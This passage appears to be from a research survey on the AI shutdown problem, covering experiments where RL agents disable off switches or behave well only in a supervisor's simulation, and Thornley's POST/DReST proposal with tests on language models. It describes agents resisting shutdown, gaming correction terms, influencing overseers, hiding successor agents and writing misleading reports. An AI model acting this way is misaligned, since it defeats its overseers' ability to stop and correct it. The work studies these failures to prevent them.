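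The result also depends on how training implements shutdown. If shutdown is an ordinary event in the environment that ends all further reward, a Q-learning agent includes the lost reward in its estimates and learns to avoid shutdown. It ignores only interruptions that replace its action with another.

### Four algorithms at an off switch

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal. A supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless it first takes a detour to disable its off switch. The algorithms are Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy. Empirical Sarsa learns from the action that was carried out, while virtual Sarsa learns from one drawn from the agent's own policy. The evolution strategy varies the whole policy and keeps whatever earns more reward.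 Each algorithm trained for 100 million steps in each of 15 runs.

A second grid has a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns the agent a small reward, but the agent then moves erratically and takes longer to reach the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
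| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The answers describe each algorithm's most likely first move. Virtual Sarsa was less steady than the table suggests. Some runs switched back and forth between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

No algorithm behaved as intended in both grids. Those that ignored the supervisor's interference also ignored the whisky's effect on their movements, because in both cases the action that followed differed from the one the algorithm chose. Langlois and Everitt explain that a designer could correct the whisky result by modelling drunkenness as part of the world and the off switch as a change to the action. The designer would then need to know beforehand which disturbances the agent should take into account.

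In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting the agent do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw both in the simulation and in reality, so the supervisor caught them every time. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, and it earned the most reward. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that the supervisor caught, because their failure reveals the flaw.

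Developers often train language-model agents by scoring a whole episode and reinforcing whatever led to a high score. This method is probably like the evolution strategy, because the score reflects what happened, including any interruptions. Developers therefore can't rely on the learning rule to make these agents indifferent to interruption, and would have to add the correction to the reward.

### Estimating the correction for a large model

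None of these works applied a correction term to a large trained model. They contain proofs, simulations with perfect foresight and experiments on small grids, in which the value of continuing is either known or easy to learn. For a language-model agent, developers would have to estimate that value at every point where somebody might stop the agent, along with any reward it would receive after being stopped.

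The value of continuing is harder to estimate than the value of shutting down, because once somebody stops the agent, nobody sees what it would have achieved. In training, developers could sometimes find out by copying the whole environment when someone presses the off switch, letting the agent finish the task in the copy, and giving the stopped agent the same score. This should work for a coding task in a sealed test environment. It takes extra computing time, and it won't work when the task involves live websites or people, because developers can't copy them.

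The alternative is to train a second network to predict the final score from the work so far. Random errors in its predictions matter little because they average out over many episodes, but consistent errors remain, and the agent can look for them. If the network overrates work that looks nearly finished, the agent can game the correction's specification by making a hopeless job look promising and getting itself stopped, which can earn more than completing the job.

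Developers also have to update the estimate as the value of continuing changes. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that was indifferent to shutdown wins the lottery and then has far more to gain by continuing. Ordinary training has the same effect more slowly. If developers measured the value of continuing at 7, and the agent has since improved enough to earn 10, the correction is 3 too low and the low-effort way to tamper gains the agent 0.5 again.

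Reward after the press is easier to handle, provided developers stop counting at that point. Suppose they set the correction at 10, the usual reward for finishing the job, because they assume a stopped agent earns nothing more. If the agent has left a copy of itself running and the copy finishes the job, the agent collects 20 by being stopped and only 10 by carrying on. Ending scoring at the press removes the extra 10, but the agent still has no reason to shut the copy down.

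## Rewards that train neutrality about when shutdown comes

A correction term has to match the value of continuing, and that value keeps changing as the agent works and improves. To avoid depending on an exact match, Thornley proposes training an agent to choose at random between short runs and long ones, and to keep doing so even when one becomes more attractive.

### Why exact indifference rarely lasts

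Thornley's reasons begin with a theorem about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent the press. Suppose the agent prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button to what it expects after a press. As Thorstad restates the theorem, this agent will reliably try to prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. The proof makes six assumptions about the agent:

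- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between options that it likes equally.
- It decides what to do now by predicting what it will choose later.
- It cares about what follows from interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

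Preventing the button press makes the agent's preferred outcome more likely, so an agent that prefers better odds of what it likes will prevent the press. Thorstad disputes the last assumption, as discussed above, but an agent that meets all six can be trusted not to interfere with its shutdown button only while it has no preference between stopping and carrying on.

Thornley points to two further theorems, one his own and one by Soares and colleagues, which imply that agents will rarely lack that preference. Both assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or rates them exactly equal. Suppose the agent that cleans up data on a server is indifferent between a two-hour run in which it cleans 200 records and a five-hour run in which it cleans 500. If the long run would now yield 501 records, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown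 to get it. If the short run would yield 201, it prefers that one and may try to get itself stopped. Thornley calls the exact balance a knife edge. A working agent's prospects shift by more than one record all the time, so it would soon stop being indifferent.

### A lack of preference that survives improvements

Thornley avoids this problem by dropping the assumption of completeness. In his example, someone is torn between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No set of numerical values can represent these choices, because if pistachio had the same value as both kinds of mint, the two mints would have the same value as each other. But plenty of people choose this way, so such preferences are possible.

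This is the preferential gap described earlier. A person's gap has limits. For example, Thornley would choose pistachio over mint if the mint had raisins in it. He wants an agent's gap between short and long runs to have no limit, so that the agent would never prefer one to the other, however much better or worse either became.

Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) states this as a condition on the agent. A trajectory is one possible run from start to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if

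1. it has a preference between many pairs of runs of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two runs of different lengths.

"Preference" again refers only to behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two runs if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. If the data-cleaning agent satisfied POST and wanted to clean as many records as possible, it would choose as follows.

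| Options | Choice |
|---|---|
| Two hours, 200 records, or two hours, 250 records | Always 250 records |
| Two hours, 250 records, or five hours, 500 records | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |
| Two hours, 250 records, or five hours, 5,000 records | Sometimes one, sometimes the other |

On this definition, an agent that picks the long run 99 times in 100 still counts as having no preference, which is a rather loose use of the word. Researchers testing POST therefore also measure how random the choice is.

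POST doesn't specify which of two equally long runs the agent should prefer. Thornley notes that an agent that wants only to make paperclips can satisfy POST as well as one that wants to make money for its user. Making paperclips is a standard example of an unintended goal, and he intends POST as a backup safeguard in case agents learn such goals. He argues separately that an agent that satisfies POST won't accept a loss to change its chance of shutdown.

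One objection is that agents with incomplete preferences are easy to exploit. Suppose the data-cleaning agent is set for a five-hour run worth 500 records. Somebody offers it a two-hour run worth 200. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It is then offered a five-hour run worth 400. If it accepts again, it ends up with a worse run than it started with. An agent that foresaw this might complete its own preferences as a precaution, and would then no longer satisfy POST.

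Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any run worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect a present choice in this way. Thornley answers that developers only need to know whether an agent can do it, and that it plainly can. That seems fair, but training must then also teach the agent to stick to its plans, and the agents in the experiments below never faced a sequence of trades like this.

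### The DReST reward

Ordinary rewards don't train an agent to choose at random. When an agent can always tell what situation it is in, some policy that never randomises is at least as good as any other. If long runs earn more than short ones, the best policy is to choose a long run every time. If they earn the same, the reward doesn't favour mixing them.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, solve this by having the agent play a series of rounds and making its reward depend on its earlier choices, which it can't see. Every round takes place in a world that looks the same to the agent. In their experiments, that world is a small grid with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown, so the agent chooses a run length by pressing the button or avoiding it. Under the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), collecting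 a coin earns

**λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m**

where

- λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose,
- *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen the present run length in this series,
- *i* is the number of the current round,
- *k* is the number of run lengths available,
- *c* is the value of the coin, and
- *m* is the highest total value the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length.

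The agent's score on the task is the fraction *c*/*m*. If the best short run collects coins worth 2 and the best long run collects coins worth 3, the agent scores 1 for either. Long runs therefore earn no more than short ones when the agent does equally well in both.

The power of λ then adjusts that score. Its exponent is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, minus (*i* − 1)/*k*, the number of times it would have chosen it by now if it had divided its choices evenly. Because λ is less than 1, the agent gets less than the full score for a length it has overused and more for one it has underused.

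In an example with four rounds, two run lengths and λ = 0.9, the agent gets full marks on the task in every round. If it always chooses the same length, the exponents on λ are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so its rewards fall from 1 to about 0.85 and total 3.70. If it chooses at random with equal chances, its average reward in round 2 is 1.001, because it is equally likely to repeat its first choice, which earns 0.9^0.5 = 0.949, or switch, which earns 0.9^−0.5 = 1.054. The table shows the results for all four rounds and adds an uneven random choice and strict alternation.

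| How the agent chooses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length every time | 1 | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.854 | 3.70 |
| At random, one length 75% of the time | 1 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 3.93 |
| At random, each length 50% of the time | 1 | 1.001 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 4.01 |
| Alternating between lengths | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 1.054 | 4.11 |

The differences are small over four rounds but grow with the number of rounds. Over 64 rounds, the number Thornley and colleagues used, an agent that always chose the same length would earn about 19, and one that chose evenly at random would earn about 67.

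The bottom row shows why the agent must not remember its earlier choices. With a memory, it would earn the most by alternating between the lengths, so it would have a firm preference in every round instead of choosing at random. Without a memory, it can't tell round 2 from round 3, so it has to use the same probabilities in both, and equal probabilities earn the most.

Hiding the count from the agent is easy on a grid. Thornley and colleagues' agents observed their position, the remaining coins and whether the button was still there, but nothing about earlier rounds. Hiding it from an agent on a real server would take more care, because a leftover file or the system clock might reveal which round the agent was in.

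To apply DReST, the training set-up has to record when each run ended, which is easy. It also needs a value for *m*, the best possible result for a run of a given length, which nobody knows outside a grid. Estimating *m* resembles estimating a correction term, but DReST tolerates much larger errors.

### Two scores and a theorem

Thornley and colleagues score a trained agent on two measures. The usefulness score is the share of the available coins it collects, given the run length it chose:

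**usefulness = sum over run lengths of (chance of choosing that length × expected coins at that length ÷ most coins possible at that length)**

The neutrality score measures how randomly the agent chooses among lengths. If *p* is the chance of choosing a given length,

**neutrality = −(sum over run lengths of *p* × log₂ *p*)**

With two run lengths, the neutrality score is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one and 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time. A 79–21 split scores about 0.74, and an 89–11 split about 0.5. Neutrality itself is the condition that an agent never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths. It needs a separate test, because an agent could choose at random, score 1, and still give something up to change its odds.

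By their theorem, any policy that earns the highest expected DReST reward over a series of more than one round also has the highest possible usefulness and neutrality scores. The power of λ is always positive, so collecting more of the available coins always adds reward, whichever length the agent chose. A perfect run scores 1 on the task at every length, so only the agent's past choices make the reward for a perfect run differ between lengths. The agent can therefore raise its expected reward by moving probability from a length it chooses often to one it chooses less often, until the two are equally likely, as the first three rows of the table illustrate.

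The usefulness score doesn't measure the loss from neutrality that Thorstad objected to earlier. In Thornley and colleagues' main example, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 3 in a long one. Ignoring the small discount for delay, an agent that always takes the long run collects 3, and one that takes each run equally often collects 2.5 on average. Both have a usefulness score of 1. If the long run's coin were worth 30, the agents would average 30 and 16, and both would still score 1.

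Thorstad compares this way of scoring to a bad argument for not paying tax. People would rather keep their money whether or not they are going to jail for non-payment, so nobody should pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely, and the score similarly leaves out the fact that pressing the button makes the run longer. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding total coins would train the agent to prefer long runs. They expect neutral agents to do useful work in practice, where shutdown times are uncertain, but nobody has tested this.

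### Agents on a single grid

Thornley and colleagues first tried DReST on agents that used a table instead of a neural network. The table listed the probability of every action in every situation, and training adjusted those probabilities. In the main example, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin collected, for 131,072 rounds each.

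The agents with the ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and collected the coin worth 3. Their average neutrality score was 0.20, and their usefulness score was 0.94. The DReST agents pressed the button about half the time. They collected the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't, for a neutrality score of 0.99 and a usefulness score of 0.90. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, because each round trained both skills at once.

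Another experiment tested what happens when *m* is wrong. The researchers left out the division by *m* and varied the value of one run length's coin from 0.01 to 100, while the other length's coin stayed at 1. With λ at 0.9, the neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. DReST therefore kept some randomness even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other, and a lower λ should widen that range. By comparison, a correction term 30% too low brought back the incentive to tamper in the base case. This comparison makes DReST look slightly better than it is, since an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that even a lopsided random choice would keep an agent from giving up reward to change the odds of each length.

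DReST suits training methods that adjust the policy directly, which developers also use to train language models. Q-learning and similar methods can't learn to randomise in the way DReST requires. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, but their result doesn't help with methods that adjust the policy directly. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Jan Leike and others in which one of these methods, A2C, learned to resist interruption on a small grid, while Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, did not.

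The tables of probabilities can't show how DReST generalises. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of nine grids and tested it on the same grid. An agent that stores each situation separately can't apply what it learned to a new one.

### New grids and new prompts

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used neural networks to test agents in unfamiliar settings. They trained agents on 976 grids with two common methods, A2C and PPO, and tested them on 200 other grids. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the same kind of choice. Each option in a prompt combined pressing or not pressing a delay button with collecting a more valuable coin, a less valuable one or none. The coins were worth up to 25 in training and 30 to 55 in testing.

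| Agent | Reward | Usefulness on the test | Neutrality on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model | DReST | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The agents with the ordinary reward settled on one run length in every grid. The DReST agents kept choosing run lengths at random in grids they had never seen, though less evenly than the table-based agents. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would get a neutrality score of about 0.75.

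To the researchers' surprise, the DReST agents also had higher usefulness scores on the new grids, by 11% for PPO and about 17% for A2C. (The paper's text reports a score of 0.75 and a gain of 18% for A2C, slightly more than its results table supports.) Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect random choice keeps agents from overfitting to those grids, as other training noise does. Part of the gain could also come from how usefulness is scored. An agent that always chooses long runs has to complete them in unfamiliar grids, while a DReST agent spends some of its rounds on short runs, which may be easier to complete. The higher score doesn't mean the DReST agents collected more coins in total.

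The language model showed POST most clearly. On 1,000 test prompts, the version trained with the ordinary reward pressed the button and took the more valuable coin every time. The DReST version did this 436 times, and the other 564 times it left the button unpressed and took the best coin available in a short run. But the test changed little except the coin values, so it tested generalisation only mildly.

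The grids offered a fixed choice between two known run lengths, which is not how a model would resist shutdown in practice, so Cullen and colleagues added a test closer to the real problem. In 100 prompts, the language model could influence a human overseer, which raised its expected reward but reduced the overseer's control. The other option earned more at each given run length and left the overseer in control. The model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer in 91% of cases, compared with 47% for the DReST model.

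That large fall is hard to interpret. DReST trains a model to choose at random between options that differ in how long it runs. If the model had only learned to choose at random whenever a prompt mentioned shutdown, it would also have influenced the overseer about half the time.

### Paying to influence shutdown

A later version of the paper includes a better test, in which the team replaced the small language model with two larger open ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both with DReST on 2,048 prompts drawn from 40 kinds of task. As before, each training prompt offered a choice between runs of known length. On 500 new prompts of this type, covering kinds of task absent from training, both models split their choices almost exactly evenly between short and long runs and almost never picked a poor option.

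In the main test, the models chose between gambles. One option left the chance of an early shutdown unchanged. The other made a longer run more likely, but lowered the score the model would get at each run length. The numbers might look like this:

| Option | Short run | Long run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 50% chance, score 10 | 50% chance, score 40 | 25 |
| Influence shutdown | 10% chance, score 8 | 90% chance, score 36 | 33.2 |

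An agent that maximises its expected score would influence shutdown, because doing so raises that score from 25 to 33.2. A neutral agent would not influence it, because doing so lowers the score from 10 to 8 in a short run and from 40 to 36 in a long one. The DReST training had included no gambles, so the models had to generalise to a new type of choice.

The team read off the probability that each model gave to each option, and summarised the 500 prompts in two ways.

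| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The second measure improved far more because it records only which option is most likely. A model that gives influencing a probability of 0.3 on every prompt has an average of 0.3 but scores zero on the second measure, as would a model that gives it 0.49. Which figure matters depends on how a developer runs the model. If the model always takes its most likely option, DReST nearly eliminated paid influence on these prompts. If it chooses at random according to the probabilities, as language models often do, Qwen would still pay to influence shutdown about three times in ten, whereas neutrality requires that it never does.

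These results are still much better evidence than the overseer test. Random choice would have pushed both models towards a probability of 0.5. Qwen moved from above 0.5 to well below it, and Llama started below 0.5 and moved further below it.

Three control tests, of 200 prompts each, checked whether the models were responding to how influencing shutdown affected their scores or just avoiding the subject. Qwen did roughly what a neutral agent should. It favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score at each run length, and was close to indifferent when it made no difference to those scores. But it leaned only weakly against influencing shutdown when this lowered both those scores and the expected score, which suggests that it understood these gambles only loosely.

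Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have left its score at each length unchanged or improved it. It seems to have learned something closer to avoiding any influence on shutdown than to neutrality about when it comes. This mistake is welcome for safety, and it resembles the aversion that a direct penalty is meant to produce. But Llama also appears to have misgeneralised its goal after training on thousands of prompts in which the reward was easy to calculate.

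### Small models and a missing comparison

All of this evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. The prompts gave the run lengths, the scores and the chances of shutdown, and each model only had to pick a labelled option. An agent on a real server would have to work out that a routine software update affects its off switch, and by how much. Cullen and colleagues plan to try DReST on agents that operate computers and browse the web, where the length of a run is one consequence of many actions.

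More importantly for choosing between the two remedies, none of the experiments compared DReST with a penalty for tampering. The comparison agents on the grids, and in the 2024 and April 2026 experiments generally, learned from an ordinary reward that favoured longer runs. The later test compared the DReST-trained models with Qwen and Llama before any DReST training. Almost any training against influencing shutdown might have improved on those baselines. A model penalised for choosing the "influence shutdown" option would probably have stopped choosing it on similar prompts, and might have scored better than 0.30.

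A fair comparison would be to train one copy of a model with DReST and another with a penalty on some ways of influencing shutdown, then give both copies the chance to influence it in ways that neither met in training. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and other trained conditions carry over to new settings. They hypothesise that POST will carry over better, partly because a run's length is easy to observe.

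## Whether a neutral agent would leave new routes alone

An agent trained with DReST may later come across a route that none of its training prompts described. Thornley offers a proof that a neutral agent would leave such a route alone if using it has some downside for the agent. The proof starts from POST and adds several conditions, and most doubts are about whether real agents and situations would meet them.

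### From random choice to allowing shutdown

An agent that picks at random between a two-hour run and a five-hour run might also pick at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that a capable agent in the wider world always chooses between gambles, never between two certain run lengths. Resisting shutdown might give a 99% chance of a long run and allowing it only a 1% chance, but both options leave some chance of each length. An agent that assigned zero probability to a length could never revise that in light of new evidence, and would bet against that length at any odds.

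The proof therefore needs conditions on how the agent chooses between gambles.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| POST | No preference between runs of different lengths | Training |
| Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL) | No preference between two gambles unless they give some chance to exactly the same lengths | POST, plus three conditions expected of competent agents |
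| If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS) | No paying to change the odds among outcomes when the agent has no preference between them | Expected of competent agents |
| Neutrality | No paying to shift probability between run lengths | POSL and ILPACS |
| Maximality | Never choosing an option when the agent prefers another one on offer, and choosing at random among the rest | Expected of competent agents |
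| Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC) | For every way of resisting, a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every run length and better at one | The situation |

An agent that satisfies Neutrality and Maximality never resists shutdown in a situation where ReSIC holds.

The step from POST to POSL is the least obvious. If two gambles have no run length in common, the agent has no preference between any possible run of one and any possible run of the other, so it has no reason to prefer either gamble. Gambles that share only some lengths are harder. Suppose the world is in one of three equally likely states, and the agent wants to earn money for its user.

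| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In two of the three states, A and B give runs of the same length, and A's is better. In the third state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference. B compares with C in the same way, and so on down to F, which compares with A in the same way. Larger tables can make each comparison as clear as needed. Thornley argues that an agent with any preferences between gambles like these would have them in such clear cases. It would then prefer A to B, B to C, and so on round to A again. Competent agents don't have circular preferences, so he concludes that they have no preferences between gambles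 that share only some lengths.

His argument for ILPACS starts with the example of an ice cream shop where a wheel picks the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Ordinary training should teach agents the same habit. If an agent fetches coffee and doesn't mind which of two identical cups it gets, bribing the barista for the right-hand one wastes the user's money, so training would discourage it.

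In tests after DReST training, Qwen chose almost evenly between run lengths but was still sometimes willing to give something up to influence shutdown. It had learned something close to POST, but not the full reluctance to make such sacrifices that should come with competence. Larger models may do better, but that is still a prediction.

### Why the argument needs no list of routes

Thornley applies the proof to a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. The numbers are the same as in the blocked-button example near the start, now arranged by run length.

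| Option | Short run | Long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown yields more paperclips in expectation, so an agent that maximises its expected total resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether the run is short or long, so the neutral agent allows it every time.

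As with an exact correction term, the comparison doesn't depend on how the agent resists, so developers don't need to foresee or detect the method. The agent only has to recognise that time and computing power used to resist can't also be used to make paperclips, which any capable agent should know. Because nearly every way of resisting involves this trade-off, Thornley expects ReSIC to hold in almost all situations.

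The size of the loss doesn't matter either. Losing a thousandth of a paperclip at each run length would be enough to stop a neutral agent from resisting shutdown, even if resisting made a million-paperclip run almost certain. This is a large advantage over a penalty, which has to grow with the value of continuing. The first premise of the nearest unblocked strategy argument also fails, because a neutral agent has no underlying preference for staying on that would drive it to search for gaps.

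### What neutrality costs in useful work

Comparing options one run length at a time often doesn't settle which is better. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent manages a user's money and can either exploit an opportunity or invest. Exploiting earns $1 at the first step and nothing at the second, while investing earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. The agent has a 1% chance of being shut down before the second step. Exploiting is better if the shutdown happens and investing is better if it doesn't, so neutrality doesn't determine which one the agent chooses.

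Neutrality+ settles it. An agent that satisfies this stronger condition maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the run lengths:

**score of an option = sum over run lengths of its expected utility given that length**

Exploiting scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The sum makes sense only if the agent has an exchange rate between a dollar in a short run and a dollar in a long one. POST doesn't set this rate, so developers have to train it. They can offer the agent two gambles, each with even odds of a short or a long run. One pays $1 if the run is short and nothing if it is long, and the other does the reverse. If the agent is exactly indifferent between them, a dollar counts equally at both lengths. Developers can change the amounts to make the agent plan as if long runs were more or less likely. In the investment example, the agent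 invests if the long run has more than a third of the total weight.

The following steps show why a neutral agent with this exchange rate follows the sum:

1. Investing is worth 0 in a short run and 3 in a long one. By neutrality, the agent prefers it to an even gamble worth 0 and 2.5.
2. By the exchange rate, the agent is indifferent between that gamble and an even gamble worth 1.25 at both lengths.
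3. By neutrality, it prefers 1.25 at both lengths to exploiting, which is worth 1 at both.
4. If its preferences are transitive, it prefers investing to exploiting.

A neutral agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is shut down. Thornley compares it to a person who is sure that nothing they do will change their chance of dying at any given moment. That person would still make long-term investments, but wouldn't spend anything trying to stay alive.

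Thorstad thinks this gives up too much. On his coin grid, an ordinary agent presses the button that extends the run, while a DReST agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer run would allow. Thorstad can make the number of lost coins as high as he likes by enlarging the grid.

The loss could be greater outside training. Suppose the agent must take a detour to press the button, and pressing makes a long run likely but not certain. Pressing then leaves the agent worse off at each run length, so a neutral agent never presses.

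Neutrality+ addresses a different worry by letting the agent give up money early in a run to earn more later in the same run. The agent still won't give up anything to make the run longer. Thornley gives an example where the loss is much larger than in the grid. An agent can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance that it is still running is 99% after honest work but 1% after stealing, because people will probably shut down a thief. The user can therefore expect $100 from honest work and $3 from stealing. But stealing earns $1 more at each run length, so a neutral agent steals.

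He replies that the agent then lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it to value theft less. Once theft adds nothing at the first step, honest work is better at each length and the agent chooses it. Developers therefore need to get only POST right at the first attempt, and can correct the agent's other preferences afterwards. This is a good reply for mistakes that people can undo, but a weaker one if the first theft does lasting harm.

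Thornley considers a case similar to Thorstad's tax argument, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not the windscreen survives, the driver would rather not have paid. Refusing is still a mistake, because the driver prefers paying and keeping the windscreen to not paying and losing it. A POST agent doesn't similarly prefer a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But its user may well prefer the longer run, and Thorstad's objection is about how useful the agent is.

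Operators can recover some of the loss by deciding the run length themselves, for instance by leaving the agent running for five hours when they want the thorough five-hour job. The loss is harder to avoid when the agent has to keep itself running, whether by renewing the lease on its server or by behaving well enough that nobody wants to stop it.

### When resisting is not costly

ReSIC can fail if resisting shutdown is part of the best way to do the task. Thornley imagines that the paperclip agent builds a factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be over its only shutdown button. No other plan would make more paperclips at any run length, so neutrality doesn't rule this one out. He calls the resistance accidental, because the agent wouldn't have interfered with the button if it had been somewhere else. He proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is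 extremely unlikely to block them all by chance.

That works if the different shutdown mechanisms have little in common. But on a server, an agent that closes idle processes to free memory might close three separate stop listeners for the same reason. A neutral agent would reliably close them if the extra memory helped at every run length.

If resisting uses no resources at all, the options tie at each length. Under Maximality, the agent chooses at random among the options it doesn't reject, so it would sometimes resist. Thornley thinks such ties will be very rare, because resisting always uses at least a little time, energy or computing power. This is less certain for persuasion, because an agent that already has to write a progress report could make it misleadingly reassuring without using any more words.

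ReSIC can also fail when the agent treats a long run as evidence that it is powerful. Thornley credits Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt with suggesting cases of this kind. Suppose the paperclip agent reasons that if it resists and is still running at the second step, it must be powerful and will therefore make 10 paperclips in that step instead of 2. Resisting is still worse in a short run but is now better in a long one. The table includes a second way of resisting, which uses fewer resources, and adds the scores under Neutrality+ with equal weights.

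| Option | Short run | Long run | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 | 10% chance, 3 | 4 |
| Resist with many resources | 10% chance, 0 | 90% chance, 10 | 10 |
| Resist with few resources | 89.99% chance, 0 | 10.01% chance, 11 | 11 |

Thornley gives several reasons to expect little trouble from this. Surviving after allowing shutdown is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals, and the agent is probably less sure about people than about its own strength. Surviving after a weak attempt to resist is better evidence of power than surviving after a strong one, so the agent prefers the weak attempt, which raises its chance of a long run by only 0.01 percentage points. As the agent learns how powerful it is, the evidence matters less, while resisting keeps using up resources.

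These replies make determined resistance less likely, but the agent in the table still resists. Neutrality alone doesn't settle whether the agent resists or allows shutdown. Neutrality+ makes it resist every time, because 11 is more than 4. Resisting with few resources is harmless only if it rarely works, but a well-judged email takes few resources and might work very well.

The worst case is an agent that values resisting for its own sake. If resisting is itself worth 2 paperclips to the agent in the original example, the total value of resisting rises to 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, compared with 1 and 3 for allowing shutdown. Neutrality then makes the agent resist. Thornley accepts this and describes it as the only kind of preference that developers need to avoid in a POST agent.

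One commenter on his proposal suggests that such a preference might come from ordinary training. An agent that has learned to get round locked doors, rivals and other obstacles could come to treat shutdown as one more obstacle, and avoid it out of habit. He replied that training for neutrality should teach the agent to treat shutdown differently from other obstacles, and compared it to training a model to misbehave when it sees "2024" but behave well when it sees "2023". The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that developers include the right contrasts between shutdown and other obstacles in training.

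### New agents and robots built in advance

Neutrality concerns when the agent itself shuts down, so it doesn't stop the agent from creating other agents that carry on afterwards. Suppose a data-cleaning agent can start a second agent that cleans 100 records, and doing so means the first cleans 5 fewer, whether its run is short or long. Starting the second agent gains 95 records at either length, so a neutral agent starts it. In an online reply, Thornley concedes that POST by itself doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do this.

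Other designs face the same difficulty. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* warns that an agent pursuing its usual goal until someone presses the button might, before the press, create child agents that resist shutdown. It proposes giving the AI two subagents that have different goals and must agree on every action.

Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to make another capable agent is to copy itself, and that copies of a neutral agent are also neutral. To make one that is capable but not neutral, it would probably have to run a training process, and would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. He also expects a neutral agent to create others openly, because it won't give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely. People could therefore notice and intervene, but they would still need to look, because a neutral copy keeps working until somebody finds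 and stops it.

A commenter on an earlier version of the proposal doubts that the agent would act openly. If it builds a successor in plain sight, people will almost certainly shut it down before it finishes. In the rare cases where they don't, they still know about the successor and may fight it. For runs of that length, the agent would then do better by keeping the successor secret, so a neutral agent might use resources to hide it after all. The proposer replied that if people watch an agent build a successor and don't shut it down, they probably don't object to the successor. The commenter thought it unclear what people's main reason for not shutting it down would be in such unlikely cases.

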